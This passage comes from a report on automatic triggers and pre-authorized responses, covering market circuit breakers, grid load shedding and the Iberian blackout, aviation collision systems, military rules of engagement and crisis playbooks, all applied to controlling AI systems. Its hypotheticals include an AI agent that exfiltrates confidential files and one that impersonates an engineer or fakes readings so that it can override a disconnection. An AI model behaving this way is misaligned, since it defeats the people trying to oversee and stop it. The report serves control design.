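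The thresholds stayed the same. The exchange still used an 8% threshold on 6 November, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) gives the same 5% rule for a sidecar on 23 November. Officials had instead turned their attention to funds, on sale since late May, that are designed to return twice the daily return of a single company's shares.

Such a fund has to sell after every fall. If it has 100 won of investors' money and a position worth 200 won, a 10% drop costs it 20 won. That leaves 80 won of investors' money and a 180 won position, so the fund must sell 20 won of the position to return to double the investors' money. Funds made these trades near the end of the day, when they could push prices down further. The Korea Herald's *Korea unveils fresh curbs on leveraged ETFs* describes an agreement among fund managers to spread the trades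 over the day, a requirement that buyers hold 30 million won in cash, and a government plan to limit how much each person can invest. Only two full halts followed between the end of July and 6 November. The curbs may have helped, but markets were also calmer for a while, with no sidecars in the first three weeks of September.

### Threshold, spacing and length of pause

Chen's main advice is to set the threshold relative to how much prices normally move. To see how much this matters, suppose for simplicity that daily price changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and that a year has 250 trading days. The table gives the number of days that would end with a fall of at least 8%.

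| Standard deviation of daily changes | Falls of 8% or more |
|---|---|
| 2% | One in about 126 years |
| 3% | About one a year |
| 4% | About six a year |

Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the first figure in particular is much too optimistic. But the pattern explains how a threshold can fire six times over decades and then eleven times in a year. In this example, doubling volatility makes halts hundreds of times more frequent, and a response designed for emergencies becomes routine.

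One remedy is to widen the threshold when prices have recently been volatile, but it would then be widest in the middle of a real crisis. Chen suggests looking for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly, which is closer to how the E-mini pause worked in 2010. Such evidence is harder to define than a percentage threshold and harder for outsiders to check.

The magnet effect also complicates testing. A trial run in which the trigger activates no response shows only how often it would fire when nobody has a reason to react to it. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on price records from before a breaker existed can badly underestimate how often it will fire, and so set the threshold too tight. The same problem would arise with any trigger, including one for AI agents, if the people or systems it governs know about it and want to act before it fires. A rival might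 also set it off on purpose.

The gap between thresholds deserves as much attention as the first threshold. After the halts on 28 and 29 July, Korean prices fell by roughly another three and five percentage points respectively, without reaching the second threshold at 15%. A two-point gap like China's would have ended trading early on both days. On 29 July, it would have locked investors in at a loss of about 10% and kept them from benefiting from that afternoon's recovery. The second threshold should be far enough from the first that a disturbance that triggers the first is unlikely to trigger both.

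The length of a pause should depend on what someone is supposed to do during it. In 2010 five seconds may have been enough because computers needed only to cancel and replace their orders. Brokers who have to telephone clients need at least the 15 or 20 minutes that exchanges now allow. Longer pauses do more harm, though, because investors worry about being unable to sell. In Chen's model this worry creates the magnet effect, so a five-second pause should hardly cause one.

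Reopening in stages may shorten the wait. CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits* explains that, since October 2020, S&P 500 futures resume trading ten minutes into a market-wide halt. If the halt in shares lasts 15 minutes, futures trade for the last five, and investors can see roughly where prices are heading. Hong Kong limits prices instead of stopping trading. When a major stock moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a fixed price band for the next five minutes. Investors get time to reconsider but can still sell if someone is willing to buy within the band.

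## Choosing an automatic action: power grids, aircraft and process plants

Whoever designs a trigger also needs an action that makes sense before anyone knows the cause. Stock exchanges can simply halt trading, because a closed market mostly stays as it was. Stopping is harder for other systems, since an airliner can't stop in midair and a chemical plant can explode if someone shuts it down the wrong way.

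The action should bring the system to a *safe state*, a condition people can leave it in without causing further harm. It should also be reversible, since some triggers will be false, and it shouldn't shift the problem to a neighboring system. For example, Perez points out that halting one train affects the others, so someone has to coordinate the stop across the rail network.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can stop a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely settle what counts as a safe state. He also describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can make an AI system always obey a shutdown command, so designers would have to rank the command above every other goal. Even then, the method works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state", because stopping an AI system can do damage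 if other things depend on it.

### Stopping in the right order

A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, often needs a *sequenced shutdown* rather than the simple stop that is enough for an escalator. According to Perez, stopping a plant abruptly can cause the chemical release that the stop was meant to prevent.

Suppose two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat. Operators add one of them slowly while a stirrer mixes the tank and a pump circulates cooling water. A button that cut all the power would stop the inflow, but it would also stop the stirrer and the pump. The chemicals already in the tank would go on reacting and get hotter, which would speed up the reaction and might burst the tank. The safe order is to close the inlet, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has died down, and only then switch off the stirrer and pump.

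Engineers also have to plan for a power failure, which stops everything at once. They can fit a spring that closes the inlet valve when the power fails, and another that opens a cooling line fed by gravity. The plant then reaches a safe state even if nobody is there to follow the procedure.

The international standard for electrical equipment on machines distinguishes three kinds of stop for similar reasons. The first cuts the power immediately, the second uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it, and the third also uses power to bring the machine to rest but leaves it on afterwards. The first kind would be dangerous on a crane that holds its load with an electromagnet, for example, because the load would fall.

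Because the order of the steps matters, fewer people should have the authority to start a shutdown. US workplace rules for plants with hazardous chemicals require written emergency shutdown procedures that state when to shut down and assign the job to qualified operators. An automatic shutdown has to follow the same sequence, and the time the sequence takes counts towards the execution step of the time test.

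A fixed sequence also depends on the system starting from a known condition. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server may leave the records split between two machines. Cutting power to the agent's data center could be worse, because it would also stop unrelated services.

### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

The voltage in European power grids alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz). When customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

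Grid operators prevent this with *automatic load shedding*, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages. Each stage acts when the frequency has stayed below a threshold for a certain time, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US power research institute. On some grids, especially those on small islands, relays also measure how fast the frequency is falling so that they can act sooner.

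Suppose customers are using 30 gigawatts (GW) when power stations supplying 2.5 GW fail, and each stage disconnects 1.5 GW of demand:

| Frequency | Customers disconnected so far | Remaining shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the failure | None | 2.5 GW |
| Falls to 49.0 hertz | 1.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Falls to 48.8 hertz | 3.0 GW | None; a surplus of 0.5 GW |

After the second stage, the frequency starts to recover, so no further stage is necessary. The remedy for a shortage is the same whether a storm, a software fault or an attack stopped the power stations, so the relays don't have to identify the cause. Operators can reconnect customers later. The cuts harm some customers so that others keep their supply, but planners can choose beforehand to spare hospitals.

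The action can lose its effect even if no one changes the plan. EPRI finds that over the last five years, load shedding around the world has tended to disconnect less demand than operators expected. One explanation is the spread of small generators such as rooftop solar panels. On a sunny afternoon, a neighborhood with many panels may be supplying power to the grid, and disconnecting it then makes the shortage worse. Many operators used to check only once every year or every few years how much demand they could shed, and mainly for peak hours. Some now display the amount in their control rooms.

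### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Load shedding failed to prevent the blackout of 28 April 2025, Europe's largest since Italy's in 2003. Bialek (2026) estimates that 55 million people lost power in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by people from two unaffected operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel concluded that many factors interacted, including poor voltage control, and that no European blackout had happened this way before.

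Voltage can be too high while frequency is too low. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Many Spanish generators were holding the voltage down that day by absorbing some of it.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows in the grid began to swing back and forth. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing the control of a cable link to France. According to a summary of the panel's first report of October 2025 in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, these measures also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, so the response was reasonable, but it left less room for any further rise.

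The automatic protections then acted within 27 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
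| 12:33:20 | Low-frequency protection disconnects the link to Morocco |
| 12:33:21 | Protection against loss of synchronism disconnects the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

The protections on the generators spread the collapse. Overvoltage can damage equipment, so disconnecting seems safe to a plant's owner. But the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose elsewhere when they disconnected. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, describe how each such disconnection raised the voltage at neighboring plants' relays and brought those plants closer to disconnecting too. The trading firms that switched off their systems in May 2010 had a similar effect on the buyers who remained.

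Some of the protections also acted too readily. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, well below Spain's upper limit of 435, but the relay measured the voltage on the plants' side of the transformer. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) finds that many protection settings violated applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. In October 2025 the panel still didn't know why the Badajoz plants and most of those in the next group had disconnected. Its final report describes the whole sequence as a cascade of overvoltage disconnections.

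Load shedding started as planned but did not limit the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says shedding worked correctly on the high-voltage grid it runs, though it lacked the data to judge the local networks. Red Eléctrica has an interest in saying so, but Albustami and Taha report that the panel reached the same conclusion about that grid. The relays measured a falling frequency and disconnected customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But this shortage arose because generators had disconnected due to high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

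It is unclear how much harm the load shedding did. Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. But the cascade was well under way when shedding began, so shedding probably hastened the collapse at most. EPRI warns that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage in grids that control voltage poorly, but this is a general observation rather than a finding about Spain. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored EPRI's review.

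The protections on the lines to France limited the damage by separating Spain and Portugal from the French grid. France lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant, and the rest of Europe was little affected. The power shortage in Spain and Portugal kept growing after the separation, but their grid had already fallen out of step with the French grid, and EPRI considers separation essential at that point.

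Connecting more *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, would have been a better action, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some when the earlier swings lowered the voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Spain had automated its response to low frequency, but not this part of its response to high voltage. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

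France switches about half of such equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices to switch in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. These schemes need careful design because badly placed or oversized devices can themselves push the voltage too high or too low.

Even Europe's official incident scale was suited to slower events. According to a chapter of the final report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds, so this one did not register. The scale is meant to classify incidents, not stop them, but an alarm with the same rule would not have sounded either.

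Recovery took much longer than the collapse. Modern Power Systems reports that Spain was meeting almost half of its electricity demand by 10 p.m. and nearly all of it by 7 a.m. the next day.

### When a machine and a person give different orders

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to estimate how soon they will meet. If two aircraft with TCAS are on course to come too close, their units exchange data so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. These instructions don't depend on how the aircraft came to be so close.

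In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, while the Russian crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing everyone on board.

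The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller, who had told only one crew to change altitude. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so each crew could believe it was doing the right thing.

International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it. A controller usually knows more about the surrounding traffic, but TCAS has fresher information about the two aircraft and can coordinate them. Its priority also lasts only until the aircraft are clear of each other, when the crews go back to following the controller.

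The automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter can take control of the aircraft. It compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. At roughly the last moment when a hard pull-up would still avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers made it wait this long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that intervened early.

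In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn and his aircraft went into a steep dive. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up while his instructor was still calling on him to recover. The US Air Force credits the system with other saves. Such claims are easier to check than the benefits of a trading halt because engineers can calculate where the aircraft would have hit the ground. Letting pilots override the system does little to reduce its protection in a case like this, because an unconscious pilot won't override it.

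The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of relying on one sensor to trigger an automatic action. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at an angle steep enough to risk a stall. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading soon after takeoff. The pilots countered the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

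The pilots could cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, but Boeing had not explained the system in their manuals before the first crash. The crew in the second crash did cut the power, but they couldn't move the tail surface back by hand at that speed, so using the override left the aircraft in an unsafe state. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It also acts only once for each high reading, with a force that pilots can always overcome.

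US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before investigators had finished establishing the cause. They could act early because a parked aircraft is in a safe state.

### Conditions for acting without a diagnosis

When the cause is unknown, an automatic action needs a measurable quantity that tracks the danger, preferably from independent sensors. It also needs one direction known to be safe and a clear rule about whose order prevails.

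| Response | Measured quantity | Safe direction | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Grid frequency | Less demand, unless voltage is too high | The relays; people have no time to intervene |
| TCAS | Time until two aircraft meet | One up, one down | TCAS over the controller |
| F-16 system | Flight path compared with terrain | Up | The pilot, if conscious |
| Original MCAS | Angle of the airflow, from one sensor | Nose down, if the reading is true | Unclear; MCAS acted again after pilots countered it |

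The safe direction may be the hardest of these to find. EPRI points out that the usual remedies, disconnecting customers and disconnecting power stations, both tend to make overvoltage worse. The choice is easier when an AI agent is copying confidential files, because cutting its outside connection stops the loss whatever the agent's purpose. If the agent runs a water utility's pumps, stopping it leaves the pumps at their last settings, which may be dangerous. Disabling one of several rival AI systems might just help another.

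The precedence rule also becomes harder to write when the system can deceive people. An engineer who can cancel an automatic disconnection may prevent a serious mistake, as a conscious F-16 pilot can. But an agent that can impersonate the engineer, or feed her false readings, could use the same override to stay connected. One compromise would let anyone on duty extend the disconnection but require someone to come in person to end it.

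## Giving standing permission to use force

Armed forces have to give some permission to fire in advance, because a ship's captain may have only a few minutes to respond to an approaching aircraft. Shooting down an airliner by mistake is irreversible, whereas a grid operator can reconnect customers whom a relay cut off by mistake. Armed forces mostly deal with this risk by leaving much to the judgment of the person on the spot, and official inquiries have examined several cases in which this went wrong.

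### How the US rules divide authority

The US standing rules of engagement date from June 2005. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the system to nesting dolls. Commanders adapt the standing rules to their region and mission, and their subordinates adapt them again, through as many as nine levels. The soldier at the end of this process carries a pocket card listing a few permissions and prohibitions.

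Much of the text is secret. The basic instruction and the main self-defense rules are unclassified, and in August 2023 the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy of the rest with many passages blacked out. In March 2026, *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still named the 2005 instruction as the baseline, and no replacement seems to have become public by late 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has attacked "stupid rules of engagement" in general terms, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argues that he has also weakened the posts and procedures meant to keep US forces within the laws of war.

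A unit may use force in self-defense against a *hostile act* or *demonstrated hostile intent*. These terms cover attacks, imminent threats, and force that impedes the unit's duties. If time allows, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The permission lasts only while the other side continues the hostile act or still shows hostile intent. The unit may use stronger means than the attacker did, but not for longer or on a wider scale than necessary.

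The drafters did not try to define hostile intent completely. Their examples for ships and aircraft are mostly blacked out, and they add that no list will cover every case. Secrecy makes it harder for opponents to stay just below the threshold for force. The drafters also urge caution before firing at an aircraft because it may be hard to identify, civilian, hijacked, lost, in distress, or carrying a defector who needs safe passage.

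Units don't have to judge intent if an authorized official has declared a force hostile. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, they may then attack members of that force because they belong to it, regardless of what they are doing, unless those members are surrendering or are too injured or ill to fight. Only a few officials may declare a force hostile.

Other changes to the rules require different levels of approval:

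| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Limit a unit's right to defend itself | Nobody |
| Limit self-defense by individuals within a unit | The unit's commander |
| Restrict a weapon or tactic on a mission | Commanders at any level, who must then inform the Secretary of Defense |
| Permit an action that the rules reserve for the Secretary | The Secretary |
| Defend foreign forces or civilians | The President or the Secretary |

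A commander can therefore tighten the rules immediately and report it afterwards, but has to ask before using a reserved power.

Outside US territory, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has reserved or restricted. For most missions on US soil, they need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the rules don't already allow. The default matters most when communications fail, because commanders must then rely on it in every case the rules don't address.

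### Firing rules in software

Some missiles arrive too fast for a ship's crew to discuss how to respond. On US Navy ships with Aegis, a combat system that tracks and engages targets, the crew can store firing conditions before a battle. For example, with invented numbers, a crew might set the system to engage anything that approaches within 20 miles, flies below 500 feet at more than 600 miles an hour, and sends no friendly identification signal. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at whatever meets the conditions unless a person stops it, but in more cautious settings a person has to approve each shot.

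The crew then supervises, but it already made much of the decision when it chose the conditions and the setting, perhaps hours earlier. A supervisor with seconds to act can realistically catch only obvious mistakes.

### Stark and Vincennes

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired back, even though the conditions for using force had been met. The US then revised its rules for the Gulf to stress that captains need not wait for an attack before defending their ships.

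On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and about seven minutes after takeoff the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft was a possible threat. Crew members told him that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. The inquiry attributed the false reports to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data, and concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on what he was told.

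Aegis displayed the correct altitude, and people decided to fire. A stored rule that allowed firing only on a descending aircraft would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented firing on an attacker in level flight. The revision after the Stark may also have contributed, since a captain who has been told not to wait will accept weaker evidence. With the same sensors and few minutes to decide, reducing missed triggers generally means accepting more false ones.

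### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to the British inquiry into the first case, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide, rather than those Iraq might have used. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense.

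In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was designed to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, with crews trained to trust the software. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in Iraq, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period.

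Two of the eleven targets in these engagements, nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft, even though two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a very low error rate. This is the same base-rate problem as with the hourly alarm. The Board noted that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone eventually.

The Board recommended better identification, better communications with the rest of the force, and more control by operators. More operator control would probably not help much without the other two, because an operator who sees only the computer's classification has little independent information to check it against.

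### An authorization that did not reach the pilots

Before 11 September 2001, US forces understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order them to shoot down a civilian airliner. The commission that investigated the attacks reconstructed what happened to the authorization that morning:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United Airlines Flight 93, the last hijacked aircraft, crashes in Pennsylvania |
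| 10:07 | The air-defense command post for the northeastern US learns that hijackers had taken the flight |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorizes fighters to shoot down hijacked aircraft |
| 10:31 | The authorization reaches the command post |

Officers at the command post did not pass the authorization to shoot to the fighters over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. These pilots had orders only to identify aircraft, but leaders in Washington believed the pilots had permission to shoot. Other fighters took off from Andrews air base near Washington with permission to fire, which had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. For a time, fighters defending Washington were flying under different rules.

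Standing permission alone would not have stopped Flight 93, because the military learned of the hijacking four minutes after the crash. The authorization also took at least 16 minutes to reach the command post, which did not pass it on. An estimate of the execution step in the time test should therefore include the time needed to give the last person in the chain an instruction they can act on.

The officers' hesitation may have been fortunate. All four hijacked aircraft had crashed by 10:31, so any airliner the fighters shot down after that would have been a false trigger, although nobody could be sure of that at the time.

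### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

Nuclear planners in the 1950s had to prepare for a surprise attack that might kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. Declassified documents show that President Dwight Eisenhower signed an authorization in May 1957 for certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, and that his administration completed the detailed instructions in December 1959.

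The authority applied only if the situation was too urgent to get a decision from the president or someone entitled to act for him. It covered attacks on the United States and on major US forces abroad or at sea. Both conditions could be met by coincidence, if a commander faced a serious local clash on a day when the telephone lines were down. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

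Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret, partly because he worried about how allies would react, and the government did not declassify the main documents for about four decades. By Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, this secrecy was a drawback, because a commitment can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows or suspects that it exists. Secrecy also kept Congress and the public from questioning the limits.

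### Targets that are visible for minutes

Self-defense and retaliation respond to a threat or an attack. The closest military precedent for responding to an opening is *time-sensitive targeting*, in which forces attack a valuable target that may soon move or hide. Before a campaign, the commander approves classes of target, such as enemy leaders or missile launchers, sets a limit on expected civilian harm, and decides which officers may approve a strike. When a target appears, staff locate and track it, check it against those limits, and ask the delegated officer to approve the strike.

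During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved all of them. That suggests the extra step delayed strikes but prevented few, although commanders may have held back proposals they expected him to refuse.

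The US air command counted 156 attacks on time-sensitive targets in that campaign, but this count does not show how many hit their targets. The best available evidence covers a subset, the 50 acknowledged strikes against Iraqi leaders. *Off Target*, a 2003 Human Rights Watch report, found that all 50 missed the people they were meant to kill. Four of the strikes it investigated killed 42 civilians. US forces had often relied on satellite-phone signals, which located a phone only to within about 100 meters, with little other evidence about who was there.

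If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 6%. Leaders in hiding are unusually difficult targets, so this figure shouldn't be applied to missile launchers. Even so, delegated approval did not help with the main problem, which was finding the target.

More time does not always solve the problem either. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, and US forces there were expecting another attack. Three days later they followed a white car through the city for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a drone strike because they believed it carried a bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

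People trying to regain control of AI systems would want to recover things as well as destroy them, and the standing rules cover a limited case of recovery. When US and foreign ships are searching for the same lost US government property at sea, the US commander first tells the foreign force whose property it is and asks it to keep clear. If the foreign force has started recovering the property, the commander tells it to stop. If it already holds the property, the steps that the Department of Defense left unredacted end with the commander asking higher authority for guidance. The rules authorize proportionate measures to prevent a foreign force from forcibly disrupting the recovery of vital assets such as nuclear weapons. But the commander seems to have less explicit permission to take something back than to keep others from taking it, and an opening among AI systems would mostly involve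 taking things back.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a way for commanders to remain responsible for weapons they can't supervise in real time. She writes that a swarm may contain too many machines to follow, a cyber defense may act too fast, and an undersea vehicle on a long patrol may do so little that its operator stops paying attention.

Devitt's remedy is for commanders to study the operation beforehand at a different speed. They could watch the cyber defense in a slowed-down simulation and work through each decision, or watch the patrol sped up. For a swarm, they could see how the results varied over many test runs. After exercises and trials with the real system, they would sign an *advance control directive* that authorizes specified future actions and makes the signers accountable for them. Training can speed up intuitive reactions, but Devitt argues that it can't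 speed up careful deliberation, which therefore has to happen before the operation.

One objection is that people cannot consent to an action in circumstances they did not foresee. In the medical version of this debate, Ronald Dworkin held that a competent person's earlier wishes should govern their care after they develop dementia. Rebecca Dresser replied that the later patient may have interests that the earlier person never understood. The military version is harder because an enemy will change the circumstances on purpose, although the commander, unlike the patient, can usually revise the directive until the system is launched.

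One reply is that a directive can specify when it stops applying. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, a patient's advance refusal of treatment does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that unforeseen circumstances would have changed the patient's decision. A control directive could similarly list its assumptions, such as that no civilian ships are in the area and that two sensors agree, and lapse as soon as any assumption fails.

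This seems a good answer for changes that people can name and measure. It is weaker for other changes, because a fast weapon has only the checks that someone thought to program, and no equivalent of the hospital doctor who may notice something odd. Letting the permission lapse can also be unsafe, since a missile defense that stops working when the situation looks unfamiliar may let the missile through.

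Such a directive would also fail to satisfy some advocates of human control. Devitt cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which calls for effective supervision with time to intervene and switch a weapon off. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if a commander had planned their use carefully.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

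In a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that this policy sets a requirement without providing a mechanism. He says a system that finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene has in practice acted without authority. Checking every step separately doesn't solve this, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack.

Oktenli would put the permission check outside the AI system, preferably in hardware that the system does not control, so that an enemy who deceives the AI cannot bypass it. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for approval and abort if none arrived. It could still gather sensor data or change position on its own. Aborting is a sensible default for a strike on a target that will still be there tomorrow. With a fleeting target, aborting means losing the chance to strike, which may be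 acceptable given the record in Iraq.

US doctrine has been moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the revision's new chapter is about the future.

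In June 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported a presidential order to speed up the military's use of AI while keeping systems reliable and controllable. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Bloomberg. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo setting deadlines for the plan followed two months later.

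Hegseth also issued an order in September 2026 that requires commanders to weigh the risk of waiting to use counter-drone equipment alongside the risk of using it, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. The order doesn't change the rules for using the equipment. If officials applied the same approach to permission to fire, they would probably miss fewer real threats but make more mistakes like the one on the Vincennes.

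## Writing crisis playbooks and rehearsing them

A ship's captain may have minutes to respond to a missile, but a government usually has days or weeks to respond to a pandemic or a bank run. Governments prepare for these slower emergencies mostly with crisis playbooks, on the assumption that officials will have time to meet and choose. Officials may not use the plan even when they have more time. In 2020 the US administration reportedly ignored its pandemic playbook, and in 2023 the Swiss authorities passed over a bank rescue plan that they could have carried out the same day.

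### What a usable playbook contains

In the earlier example of the software company, an AI agent was copying confidential files to an outside server. A playbook entry such as "consider restricting network access in consultation with senior management" would not have helped the engineer on call. A more useful entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision point | Outgoing traffic has been above its usual peak for five minutes and the engineer on call can't explain it |
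| Action | Close the outside connection of the agent's servers |
| Owner | The engineer on call, or the security desk if the engineer doesn't answer within three minutes |
| Money and contracts | A forensics firm is already on contract, and the owner may spend up to $50,000 without approval |
| Contact routes | Telephone numbers on paper for the cloud provider and the largest customers, because the agent may be able to read email |

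If a playbook entry has no decision point, waiting another hour nearly always seems reasonable, since the evidence will probably be better by then. An entry without an owner also causes delay if several departments share the work and each assumes another will act. Money and contracts are easy to leave out because someone has to commit funds before an emergency justifies the spending.

Leaders may also prefer to improvise. Sometimes they have good reason, because they can see things the drafters couldn't. But a plan is easy to dismiss when a previous government wrote it or when nobody in the room has read it.

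### An American playbook that nobody had to open

US officials wrote the National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016) using lessons from the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The playbook lists questions to ask, the agencies that can answer them, and decisions for senior officials. The diseases it covers include novel coronaviruses.

They also set early triggers. A single human case of a dangerous new disease anywhere in the world raised the threat level to "elevated", and several confirmed cases of a pathogen with pandemic potential raised it to "credible".

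In the playbook, a higher threat level mostly led to more questions and meetings. For threats that required an immediate decision, it provided a protocol for convening all the relevant agencies. It left officials to work out funding with the budget office early in an outbreak. So the playbook had decision points and contact routes, but few of its steps were strictly pre-authorized.

White House biodefense staff gave the 69-page pandemic playbook to Donald Trump's transition team, according to CommPRO's *Missing the Opportunity for a Whole of Government Response*. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*, relaying Politico's reporting, reports that the administration did not use it in 2020. The playbook would have advised the administration in mid-January to obtain medical supplies, activate the relevant agencies and agree on a communication strategy. Administration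 officials said newer plans had replaced it.

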